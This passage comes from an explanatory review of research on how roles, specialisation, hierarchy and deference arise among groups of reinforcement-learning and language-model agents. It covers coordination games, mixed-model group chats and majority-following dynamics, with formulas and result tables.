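To see whether newcomers would learn an existing hierarchy, the researchers replaced some of the agents in a trained group with untrained ones, then trained the newcomers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched those among the agents they had replaced, compared with 50% expected by chance. Each experienced agent had learned only its own relationships, but these could be enough to pass on much of the hierarchy. For example, if the experienced agents ranked third and fourth, they would yield to the newcomers in the top two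 places and dominate those in the bottom two. The top two would then learn to play hawk and the bottom two to play dove, and they could keep these habits when they met each other.

The comparison with animals is weaker. The agents' ranks resembled those in 14 groups of four hens, where birds also tended to keep their positions, but the researchers used only populations without loops for this comparison. They also compared populations of 12 agents with 20 groups of 12 male mice. In both, loops were least common at the top and bottom of the hierarchy. However, the researchers had chosen the agents' learning rate to make the two as similar as possible, so the match is poor evidence that the same process produced both.

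A dominant agent in this experiment gets more of the reward but doesn't direct anyone's work, so it would not be a coordinator or a de facto leader.

### Authority and the division of labour

In *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation*, Williams (2006) gave some agents the power to command others and measured how differently the members of each group behaved. The dissertation is sometimes mistaken for recent work because it appeared on a preprint server only in 2025. Its agents belong to tribes that build towers by finding bricks numbered one to five and stacking them in order. Each agent learns with its own two neural networks, one for actions and one for signals. A signal can give the location of a brick or command another agent to act.

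Williams measured differentiation by counting how often each agent followed one behaviour with another, such as fetching a brick and then returning to the tower. The score is the average variation in these frequencies between members of a tribe.

| Who could command whom | Score with a rival tribe | Score without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could command | 32.62 | 12.62 |
| Anyone could command anyone | 39.25 | 12.28 |
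| Older agents could command younger ones | 39.31 | 10.95 |
| Higher scorers could command lower scorers | 36.10 | 12.02 |

With a rival present, tribes where authority was based on age were about 20% more differentiated than tribes without authority. But tribes in which anyone could command anyone scored just as high, so the hierarchy itself probably wasn't responsible. Commands also taught younger agents, which is another possible explanation. Without a rival, the tribes with no authority had the highest score. Williams decided who held authority in every case, so the experiment doesn't show leaders emerging.

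Another problem with the measure is that agents behaving at random scored 105, so a high score can reflect noise. The record of one successful tribe is more persuasive. Five of its agents each concentrated on bricks of a different number, and a sixth mostly explored and defended.

More differentiated tribes also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. This relationship seems to depend on the task. In 15 trials where bricks could go on the tower in any order, average differentiation rose from 38 to 52, but its correlation with score fell from 0.58 to −0.13, which was not statistically different from zero.

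### When specialisation pays

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, derive a condition for when agents should behave differently. Each of *N* agents divides one unit of effort among *M* tasks, and *r*ᵢⱼ is the effort agent *i* puts into task *j*. An inner function *T* turns all the effort on a task into a score for that task. An outer function *U* combines the task scores into the team's reward:

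R = U(T(*r*₁₁, …, *r*_N1), …, T(*r*₁M, …, *r*_NM)).

The gain from specialisation is ΔR = R_het − R_hom, where R_het is the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently from one another, and R_hom is the best reward when they must all divide it the same way.

The answer depends on whether a task's score rises or falls when the same total effort is spread less evenly across agents. A function *T* is Schur-convex if T(x) ≥ T(y) whenever *x* is at least as uneven as *y*. This means that *x* and *y* have the same total and, for every *k*, the *k* largest entries of *x* add up to at least as much as the *k* largest entries of *y*. For example, (1, 0) is more uneven than (0.5, 0.5). *T* is Schur-concave if the inequality between T(x) and T(y) is reversed.

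Amir and colleagues prove that if *T* is strictly Schur-convex and the reward rises with every task score, specialisation increases the reward unless every best uniform plan assigns all the agents to one task. If *T* is Schur-concave, specialisation never increases the reward.

Suppose two agents must do testing and documentation, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores because both tasks have to be done. The table compares having each agent split its time equally between the tasks with giving each agent one task.

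| A task's score is | Both agents split their time | One agent per job | Best possible gain from specialising |
|---|---|---|---|
| the largest effort by any one agent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| the average effort | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| the smallest effort by any agent | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first row describes work in which a second agent only repeats what the first has done. If both spend half their time on testing, they both do the same half of the work. In the second row, their efforts add up, so it doesn't matter which agent does what. The third row describes work that needs every agent, such as a review that all of them must complete.

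These results assume that agents can divide their time. If each agent had to choose a single job, specialisation would also raise the score in the second row. Two agents choosing the same job would leave the other job undone and score 0, while one agent per job would score 0.5.

In a simple game with four agents and four tasks, training produced exactly the gains that the theory predicted. The theory also predicted which rewards would favour diversity in simulated navigation, tag and football. In the navigation task, separate networks lost their advantage once agents with a shared network could sense one another well enough. These agents had learned to behave differently while using the same weights.

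Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, ask a more practical question: how much faster would the work go if every agent did the whole job independently? For two agents, their formula is

S = 1 / Σ(*f*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ),

where *f*ᵢ is the fraction of time that step *i* takes. The speed-up *s*ᵢ is 2 if both agents can do that step at once and 1 if only one can. If half the work of making soup needs the kitchen's only pot, S = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33. A second pot raises S to 2, and each agent can then make its own soup without waiting. The lower S is, the more the agents should gain by specialising.

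They tested this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup. Across 3,200 kitchens, specialisation correlated with S at −0.49. In a smaller experiment that kept every kitchen the same size, the correlation was −0.67, and S predicted with 91% accuracy whether a pair would specialise. Pairs usually either specialised strongly or hardly at all.

Training also tended to produce specialists in environments with more possible situations, even where generalists would have been faster, perhaps because a narrow job is easier to learn. A division of labour therefore doesn't prove that the task needed one.

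The formula doesn't account for agents that switch roles partway through or for the extra work of coordinating larger teams. Even so, it may help predict where roles will appear among language model agents. Agents fixing a list of unrelated bugs have little reason to specialise, like cooks in a kitchen with plenty of pots. They have more reason to specialise when only one of them can use the test server at a time.

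### Language models that train together

In *Socialized Learning and Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Akin, Raman and colleagues (2025) report that two agents based on a vision-language model took on more distinct roles as they learned to assemble machines. The researchers scored specialisation from 0, when the agents had identical mixes of actions, to 1, when they had no actions in common. The score rose to about 0.85 when the agents also learned by observing each other and from the results of their messages, compared with about 0.6 when they learned only from reward.

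However, the researchers had assigned one agent as the Planner and the other as the Builder. The Planner had the full blueprint but couldn't move any parts, while the Builder could move parts but had an incomplete blueprint, so much of the difference was built into the task. The paper's figures also deserve little weight because it lists puzzling affiliations, including a University of Pilibhit in Aurangabad, which is in a different state from Pilibhit.

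Most language model agents in use were not trained together. Developers train a model and then run several copies of it, so the copies have never been rewarded for taking different jobs or learned through repeated conflict which of them should yield. Results from reinforcement learning therefore don't imply that these copies will develop roles. A nickname may work like an agent's ID, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily teach a model to use it to choose a job.

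Joint training of language models has begun, as Epoch AI predicted, though much of it keeps the roles fixed. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) found that most earlier work used either fixed roles or limited forms of interaction. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes the two main designs, in which agents either share weights and differ only in their role prompts or each have their own weights. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), one agent searched for information and another wrote the answer. Shared trainable weights worked slightly better at first, but separate weights overtook them as the agents specialised.

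Training can also teach agents to coordinate their assigned roles. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) studied a generator that produced answers and an evaluator that decided whether to try again. The evaluator learned when a retry was worthwhile, and the generator learned to complete the retried attempts. A single policy trained alone did not learn this joint strategy. In two other setups, one with voting and one with a coordinator and workers, training a single agent worked as well or better.

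Roles have also appeared in jointly trained language models without a designer assigning them. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports specialisation in Cleanup, a game in which agents must remove pollution so that apples can grow. In Overcooked, the same training left one agent mostly idle, which could not be seen from the team's high reward. That agent waited on 72% of its choices, while the other spent about 69% of its choices loading onions. This could be mistaken for a division of labour, but the agents never handed each other anything, and each could deliver soup when run alone.

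In *Avalon-M1*, the agents share a single group reward, with no individual credit, and learn their roles and hierarchy instead of getting them from the harness. The paper also reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a bonus for collaboration to the team's reward. Clearing the agents' contexts would erase a rank that arose in conversation, but not a tendency to lead or follow that they had learned in training.

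## Experiments on whether language model agents take different parts

Researchers test whether language model agents take different roles without joint training by giving a group a task, assigning no roles and recording what each agent does.

### Copies tend to make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running the same model, that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a code branch (a separate line of work in a repository) called "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen almost any name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each agent had to create something impressive, and over half built ray tracers, which draw images by simulating light, or compilers that can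 compile themselves. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Copies with nearly identical contexts tend to favour the same option, so all of this can happen without one agent influencing another. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. These cases are illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

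Agents that behave alike can do badly when they share a limited resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs.

Mixing different language models does not necessarily make agents choose differently from one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) paired different models and had them try to choose the same option. They agreed 53% of the time, compared with 31% for people. They also agreed more often than people when they had no reason to match.

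Copies of a model tend to make the same choice, which helps when agents need to match and hurts when they need to differ. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies were more likely to duplicate each other's choice than to take different roles. Knowing that the other player is a copy doesn't help, because it gives neither player a reason to be the one that chooses differently. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a similar difficulty when an agent tries to predict its copy's choice. If two targets look equally good to the agent, it will predict that they look equally good to the copy, so it still won't know which one to leave for the copy.

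Agents can sometimes break the tie if they have a source of randomness. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), agents on a triangular grid each took one of three roles, and any two neighbours in the same role were in conflict. The researchers gave the agents a die and let them decide whether to roll it and what odds to use. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 eventually reached a state without conflicts.

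In a separate set of 96 queries, Claude chose to leave its current role ten times, reasoning each time that a neighbour in the same role sees the same situation, so the conflict remains if both stay. This is the standard argument for breaking symmetry at random. It doesn't quite fit the grid, because neighbours never moved at the same time. The die helped there mainly by getting agents out of arrangements that no single move could improve.

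### A game that identical strategies cannot win

Riedl presented an experiment at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 that used a game in which groups do worse when their agents all act alike. Ten agents each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk to each other and don't know how many others there are. After each guess, they learn only whether the group's total was too high or too low, and they can see their own past guesses and this feedback from earlier rounds.

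The prompts tell every agent to use binary search, which means guessing the middle of the range that is still possible. This works well for one player. Suppose the target is 87 and all ten agents do it in the same way, rounding down:

| Round | Each agent's guess | Group total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | too high |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | too low |
| 4 | 9 | 90 | too high |
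| 5 | 7 | 70 | too low |
| 6 | 8 | 80 | too low |

Each agent has now seen that 8 is too low and 9 is too high. Ten equal guesses add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can alternate between 80 and 90 forever without reaching 87. Riedl simulated agents that followed binary search mechanically and found that they solved the game only when the target was divisible by the size of the group.

The group can escape in two ways. In the first, seven agents guess 9 and three guess 8, for a total of 63 + 24 = 87. They could reach this split by luck. If each agent tossed a coin to choose between 8 and 9, exactly seven would choose 9 in about 12% of rounds. In the second, nine agents keep guessing 8, for a total of 72, while the tenth searches alone for the missing 15, which would take at most six guesses. Only the second solution involves lasting roles, so winning the game does not show that a group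 has lasting roles.

In preliminary tests on 7,150 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. For the main experiment, Riedl chose groups of ten because they seemed to find the game hardest, and ran 200 groups under each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt gave the rules, the agent's own history and the advice to use binary search.
- The persona prompt added a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. Each group drew ten biographies from a set of 20.
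- The third prompt kept the persona and also told the agent to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing and adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

The third prompt makes it harder to call the resulting roles emergent because it tells all the agents to look for complementary roles, although it doesn't tell any agent which role to take.

### Testing for lasting differences

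To test whether members of a group differed, Riedl first subtracted an equal share of the target from every guess. With a target of 87 and ten agents, an equal share is 8.7, so a guess of 12 becomes +3.3. He then fitted a mixed model, a statistical model that separates what all the agents do in a round from what each agent tends to do. In its fullest form, it is

*y*ᵢₜ = *β* + *u*ₜ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*t* + error,

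where *y*ᵢₜ is agent *i*'s adjusted guess in round *t* and *β* is the overall average. The term *u*ₜ captures shifts that all agents share in a round, such as everyone going lower after "too high". An agent that usually guesses above the others has a positive *a*ᵢ, and *b*ᵢ shows whether its difference from them grows or shrinks over time.

Riedl fitted the model without *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, then with *a*ᵢ, then with both, and used likelihood ratio tests to check whether each addition improved the fit by more than chance would. A group counted as differentiated if at least one addition improved the fit at *p* < 0.05. Because there are two tests, up to about 10% of groups with no real differences could be counted as differentiated.

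Differentiation among the GPT-4.1 agents was more common with personas than without, and more common still with the third prompt. But the three prompts did not produce significantly different success rates. Riedl repeated the experiment on four other models, with 100 groups per prompt:

| Model | Differentiated: plain | Persona | Third prompt | Solved: plain | Persona | Third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
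| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 92% | 80% | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 77% | 86% | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 77% | 86% | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 89% | 94% | 97% | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The agents in most groups differed from one another even with the plain prompt, when nothing distinguished them at the start. Chance and memory may be enough to explain this. In round 2, for example, the middle of the range is 12.5, which one agent may round up and another may round down. Each agent's guess then stays in its context and affects its later guesses, so the difference can last even if neither responds to the other. Riedl attributes the differences under the plain prompt to noise and temporary drift.

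The smallest model's results show most clearly that agents can differ without dividing the work. At least 80% of its groups were differentiated, but no more than 14% solved the game. Most groups kept overcorrecting in one direction and then the other.

Personas had a more consistent effect, but their content did not seem to matter. No particular persona significantly affected success (*p* = 0.24), and groups with more varied personas did no better. Personas may therefore help by making each agent's input different, much like the agent IDs used in reinforcement learning.

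Qwen3 reasons at length before answering, and some of its agents kept repeating the same reasoning because they could not reconcile 8 being too low with 9 being too high. Riedl added an instruction to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once. This may have helped some agents keep their guesses while others changed theirs, so Qwen3's results are not strictly comparable with those of the other models.

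### Whether the group is more than its members

Riedl also tested whether a group as a whole behaved in ways that its individual members did not explain. He measured this with mutual information, *I*(A; B), the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For example, if B is the result of a fair coin toss and A reveals that result, the mutual information is one bit.

Synergy is information that several agents provide together but not separately. Suppose two agents are each equally likely to guess high or low, and the next total will be too high if exactly one of them has just guessed high, and not otherwise. Knowing one guess doesn't help predict whether the total will be too high, but knowing both is enough to be certain, so the pair has one bit of synergy.

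The first of Riedl's two main tests, the practical criterion, compares the group's total with its members:

S = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t* (its total minus the target), and *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s adjusted guess. Riedl simplified every value to high or low. The score is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' adjusted guesses do when the predictive power of each guess is measured separately and then summed.

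The subtraction penalises agents that duplicate one another. If ten agents alternate in step between guessing 8 and 9, the group's error predicts its next error perfectly, which contributes one bit. Each agent's guess also predicts the next error perfectly, so ten bits are subtracted and the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A group could therefore contain some synergy and still score below zero.

The second test, called emergence capacity, looks at pairs. It splits what two agents' current guesses reveal about their next guesses into four parts:

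*I*({*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ}; next pair of guesses) = Uniqueᵢ + Uniqueⱼ + Redundant + Synergy.

Each unique part comes from one agent alone, the redundant part is available from either agent, and the synergy requires both. A group's score is the median synergy over all its pairs.

For each group, Riedl compared the real score with scores from copies of the data shuffled in time. About 3.5% of the 600 groups (roughly 21) passed the practical criterion at *p* < 0.05, fewer than the 5% or so (about 30) expected by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled all the groups' *p*-values, the combined *p* was below 10⁻¹⁶.

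Both results can be true. Fisher's method, which he used for pooling, adds up the logarithms of all the *p*-values:

X² = −2 Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

Many weak results in the same direction can therefore combine into a very strong one. If all 600 groups had *p* = 0.25, none would be significant individually, but the combined *p*-value would still be below 10⁻¹⁶. The pooled result is evidence that the collection of groups differs from the shuffled data. It does not show that any particular group is an integrated team, and someone running one group of ten agents could not use this test to find out whether theirs is.

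The pooled result also varied between models. It was significant for Llama 3.1 70B (*p* = 0.015) and Qwen3 (*p* = 0.0002), but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash (*p* = 0.66) or Llama 3.1 8B (*p* = 1). The pooled result for emergence capacity was significant for all four models.

More of the GPT-4.1 groups passed the emergence capacity test individually: 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt. The third prompt produced the most differentiation but had the fewest groups with significant synergy. This may be because the game's feedback connects each round's guesses to the next, even if no agent has a role. Riedl tried to remove this effect by using the simulated binary searchers as a baseline and sorting guesses into three levels instead of two. Only the third prompt then passed (*p* = 0.025). But with three levels and a simpler correction for trends over time, it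 was the only prompt that failed (*p* = 0.99), so the conclusion about synergy depends on how the data are analyzed.

A test of three agents at a time gives better evidence that the third prompt had an effect. Three agents' guesses together helped predict the group's next error under that prompt, but not under the other two. However, the third agent's guesses added almost no information beyond that from the best pair. Riedl interprets this to mean that the agents converged on a shared approach, which made the group more predictable without requiring a complex division of labour.

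Groups with both more synergy and more redundancy were more likely to succeed (*p* = 0.014), though neither predicted success alone. This fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different contributions. The evidence that the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy was borderline (*p* = 0.053).

### How people play the same game

The game comes from psychology. In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, Roberts and Goldstone (2011) had 106 students play it in 18 groups of 2 to 17. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds. In half of the games, the feedback also gave the size of the error, such as "too high by 17".

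People in large groups began to play different parts. Some kept adjusting their guesses while others changed theirs little or not at all, and individuals became more consistent as a game went on. Large groups solved games faster when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted. Many participants said afterwards that they had stopped adjusting near the target because they assumed someone else would do it. In groups of two or three, members became more alike over successive games.

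Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2023) review this and related experiments in *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* and suggest that roles emerge when each member acts to complement what it expects the others to do. In the third prompt, Riedl asks agents to do almost exactly that.

In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) reanalysed the students' games and found that groups of ten or more solved only 35% of those with "too high" or "too low" feedback. Riedl cites the human research as showing that groups of people reliably solve the game through specialised roles, which is too strong a claim for large groups. There were also only four groups of ten or more, and unlike Riedl's agents, the students could see how many people were in the room.

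Maini and colleagues then had language models play in groups of the same sizes with the same targets. In large groups with "too high" or "too low" feedback, the best models did about as well as people. DeepSeek-V3 solved 45% of games when prompted to reason step by step, and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% without that prompt. Knowing the size of the error helped people, who then solved 50% of games, but it helped the models much less consistently.

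In games where players were told the size of the error, 19% of people in large groups kept the same guess throughout, as did 12% in medium groups and 4% in small ones. No language model agent did so in any condition. Agents usually changed their guesses in nearly every round, and they tended to overcorrect where people undercorrected. Human groups improved over the ten games, but most groups of agents hardly did.

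Maini and colleagues tried two ways of making the agents differ. Groups that mixed three models guessed more diversely, but with four or more players they solved none of the 45 games in which players were told the size of the error. The researchers also told agents to develop a consistent role unlike the others', which made games longer in five of six comparisons. However, they tested this instruction only in groups of two or three, where people don't seem to specialise either, and they also told these agents the group's total.

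Training had a clearer effect. The researchers rewarded a Qwen2.5 model for repeating its previous guess when it gave a coherent reason. During training, the chance that an agent would keep its guess rose from nearly zero to nearly 100%. Groups often did best at intermediate probabilities, when some agents kept their guesses and others changed them. Every agent had the same tendency, so different agents could keep their guesses in different rounds. This could give the group some of the benefit of a division of labour without any agent having a lasting role.

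These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may play better. The agents also had no way to agree on who should hold still.

### Group chats without assigned roles

El Kandoussi's agents could talk to each other, and their 208 chats contained 13,786 messages. Most groups contained seven different models. An eighth, DeepSeek R1, was deliberately made unavailable, and each attempt to use it posted an error notice to the chat.

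Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled every message, and a label counted only if both assigned it. An agent's profile is how often it did each of five things: send a short message with no substance, comment on the conversation itself, assign a task to another agent by name, name at least two technologies, and agree with an agent by name.

El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity:

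cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where *a*ₖ is how often the first agent showed behaviour *k* and ‖*a*‖ is the square root of the sum of the *a*ₖ². Two agents with the same mix of behaviours score 1, and two with no behaviours in common score 0. For example, suppose one agent assigns tasks in 30% of its messages and names technologies in 40%, while another sends empty messages 40% of the time and names technologies 30% of the time. Only naming technologies overlaps, so their similarity is (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.48.

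| Group | Average similarity | *p*, compared with first row |
|---|---|---|
| Seven different models with nicknames | 0.56 | |
| Same, without the list of other agents | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| Same, without the agent's own nickname | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Same, with real model names | 0.77 | 0.001 |
| Same, with an empty prompt | 0.89 | below 0.001 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.000006 |

The mixed groups were much more varied than the groups of copies. Some of their members were also consistently more likely than others to assign tasks, which the study flagged as leadership (*p* < 0.001). But the flag doesn't show whether anyone carried out the tasks.

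El Kandoussi argues that these differences come from interaction, because they almost disappeared when each model worked alone. In groups, 64.3% of messages showed at least one of the five behaviours, compared with 4.2% in isolation, where four of the behaviours never appeared.

Those zeros are weak evidence, because a solitary agent has nobody to talk to. Naming technologies is the only behaviour that makes as much sense alone as in a group, and it fell from 39% of messages to 4%. This could be a real effect of the group, or a solitary agent may set out its plan in one message and have little to add in the remaining rounds.

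Each model's existing habits are a plausible alternative explanation. One model may tend to hand out tasks whenever there is someone to receive them, while another tends to agree. These habits would appear only when the models work together, even if no agent had adapted to the others. Particular models differed from one another consistently across chats, which fits this explanation. If the group had created the roles afresh each time, the same model would be more likely to lead in some chats and follow in others.

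But habits cannot be the whole explanation, because seven different models with an empty prompt were about as similar to each other as copies of one model, and their differences appeared only in some contexts. It isn't clear which part of the prompt mattered. Removing the list of other agents changed nothing, and the effect of removing the nickname was not significant, but each of these tests had only 15 chats. Using real model names made all the agents more technical and less likely to assign tasks or agree, and no model became dominant.

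The comparison with copies is also limited because El Kandoussi tested copies of only one model, and another model's copies might vary more. The group of copies also lacked the broken agent, whose error notices gave the mixed groups something extra to respond to.

That broken agent provided some direct evidence of interaction. Across 21 of the standard chats, El Kandoussi counted 13 responses to its absence. Eight only mentioned it, two took over some of its work and three reassigned its tasks. These agents changed what they did because another agent was absent, which a fixed habit of assigning tasks would not fully explain. But this happened in only six chats, and it doesn't show that any agent kept its new job.

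### Model, persona, context or interaction

Assigning roles reliably makes copies of a model behave differently. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested three models on competition mathematics. They gave three copies of each model the roles of Planner, Executor and Reviewer, then removed every instruction about who should do what. With roles, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds. Without roles, they did so in 85% to 98%, each solving the whole problem instead of a part of it.

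The prompt without roles asked every agent for its current best answer, which probably explains some of this change, but the copies still did not divide the work on their own. Most of the original division depended on an instruction that prohibited the Planner from answering.

As in Riedl's game, more differentiated teams were not more successful. Removing the roles didn't make the team's first answers less accurate. The roles did affect what happened after a wrong answer, because the team could submit an answer and receive feedback only with the Reviewer's approval, which it often withheld. In a test with one model, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but had the team submit an answer every round, and the share of initially wrong answers that the team later corrected rose from 20% to 61%. An assigned role can thus give one agent much control over the group's work without improving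 the group's performance.

Mixing different models can also make a group more varied, as it did in El Kandoussi's chats, but a mixed group may behave almost uniformly when the prompt is empty. In Maini and colleagues' game, variety did not help the group. Similarly, personas gave Riedl's agents more distinct patterns of guessing but did not make most groups of GPT-4.1 agents more likely to win.

Accumulated context may matter more over longer periods. *OpenLife* (2026) followed agents that ran for several months and measured how easily their writing could be told apart. In unprompted messages, the agents were almost indistinguishable in early April, became most distinct in mid-May and remained fairly distinct through June. In group conversation, they stayed alike throughout. Their growing histories are a more likely cause than differences between the models they ran on, which should have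 been visible from the start. Anthropic also reports that some of its agents with identical prompts learned to specialise during a long search for software flaws.

Interaction is the hardest cause of role differences to establish. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), agents decided whether to enter a bar that could become too crowded. They split into groups inside and outside, and some stayed outside until the end. One agent encouraged and supported the others, which the paper describes as taking on a social role. But another agent produced three types of message at different times, which looks more like responding to circumstances than keeping a role.

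Copies of a model differ most reliably when a designer gives them different instructions, though chance differences can also last if they remain in the agents' contexts. In groups that mix models, the agents already differ at the start. Interaction can change what agents do, as the responses to DeepSeek's absence show, but such a change alone is not a lasting role. None of these experiments moved the same agent between groups to test whether its role changed when the other agents were different.

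## Experiments on whom agents defer to

An agent can defer to a majority or to a particular member of its group, but only the second makes that member a leader. Suppose six agents favour one plan, three favour another, and a tenth joins the six. The tenth followed the majority if it would have joined any six agents, but if it joined because agent A was among them, A has some authority over it. The final vote is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change either how many agents hold an answer or which agents hold it.

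### Following the majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026) studied agents that had no reason to prefer one option to another. The agents ran on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, and each started with one of two options at random. At each step, the program picked one agent, showed it the current choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) notes that their prompts never told them to follow the majority.

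Most of them followed it anyway. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where *m* is the number of agents choosing the first option minus the number choosing the second, divided by the size of the group. The majority force, *β*, sets how strongly agents follow the majority. At *β* = 0 they choose at random. If 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, *m* is 0.2, and an agent picks that option 60% of the time at *β* = 1 and 77% of the time at *β* = 3.

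When *β* is below 1, a large group never forms a lasting majority. Full agreement requires *β* to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models *β* also fell as groups grew, so each model had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models generally had higher limits, so today's models may agree in even larger groups.

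The formula counts every agent equally, so it cannot represent a leader. Even so, one agent can tip an evenly divided group. With 50 agents and *β* = 3, a single switch raises every other agent's chance of choosing the same option from 50% to 56%. Any other agent would have had the same effect by switching, though someone reading the record might mistake the one that switched for a leader.

### How group size changes the outcome

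*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which agents meet in random pairs. Each agent picks one of two words without seeing its partner's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five meetings and never sees the rest of the group.

Running a language model for every choice would have taken too much computation in large groups. The researchers instead recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories. A program could then look up these probabilities to simulate thousands of agents. Direct runs of the models gave similar results.

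Larger groups settled on the same word more consistently. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in agreement on "African" was:

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups did not always settle on the word a single agent preferred. Llama 3.1 agents initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

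In a small group, an early match between two agents can spread to everyone, so those two may have a large influence by luck. In a large group, an early match hardly affects the result, because the model's own tendencies determine it.

De Marzo and colleagues found that large groups often fail to agree, whereas nearly all of Flint's groups agreed. The experiments differ enough in design to explain these results. Flint's agents had memories, earned points for matching and met one partner at a time, while De Marzo's saw the whole group and had nothing to gain from agreement.

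### Minorities that never change their minds

A committed minority is a set of agents that give the same answer whatever the others do. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes work in which minorities influenced the outcome for a whole group of AI agents.

De Marzo's formula gives a rough idea of how large such a minority must be. Suppose a share *c* of a large group is committed to the first option, and everyone else starts with the second and follows the formula. The committed agents each contribute +1 to the average opinion, and the others contribute tanh(*βm*) on average. The group therefore settles where

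*m* = *c* + (1 − *c*) tanh(*βm*).

If *c* is small, this equation has a solution with *m* below zero, so the old convention survives. That solution disappears once *c* exceeds about 9% when *β* is 1.5, 16% when *β* is 2, and 24% when *β* is 3. A minority must therefore be larger to turn agents that follow the majority more strongly. These figures are calculated, not measured, and real agents may remember who has disagreed with them and respond differently.

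A committed agent has influence because it keeps voting the same way while the others change, whether or not they recognise or respect it. One such agent in a group of 50 makes up 2% of it, too small a share to change the convention at any of these values of *β*.

### When the majority is wrong

Following a majority can be sensible when there is a right answer. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the same answer from five copies may be little better evidence than an answer from one.

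*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested how models respond to right and wrong majorities. Four small open-weight models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then saw answers from six scripted peers, who gave no reasons, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

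| Change of answer | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| From right to wrong | 15.6% | 62.9%, when all six were wrong |
| From wrong to right | 32.7% | 51.5%, when all six were right |

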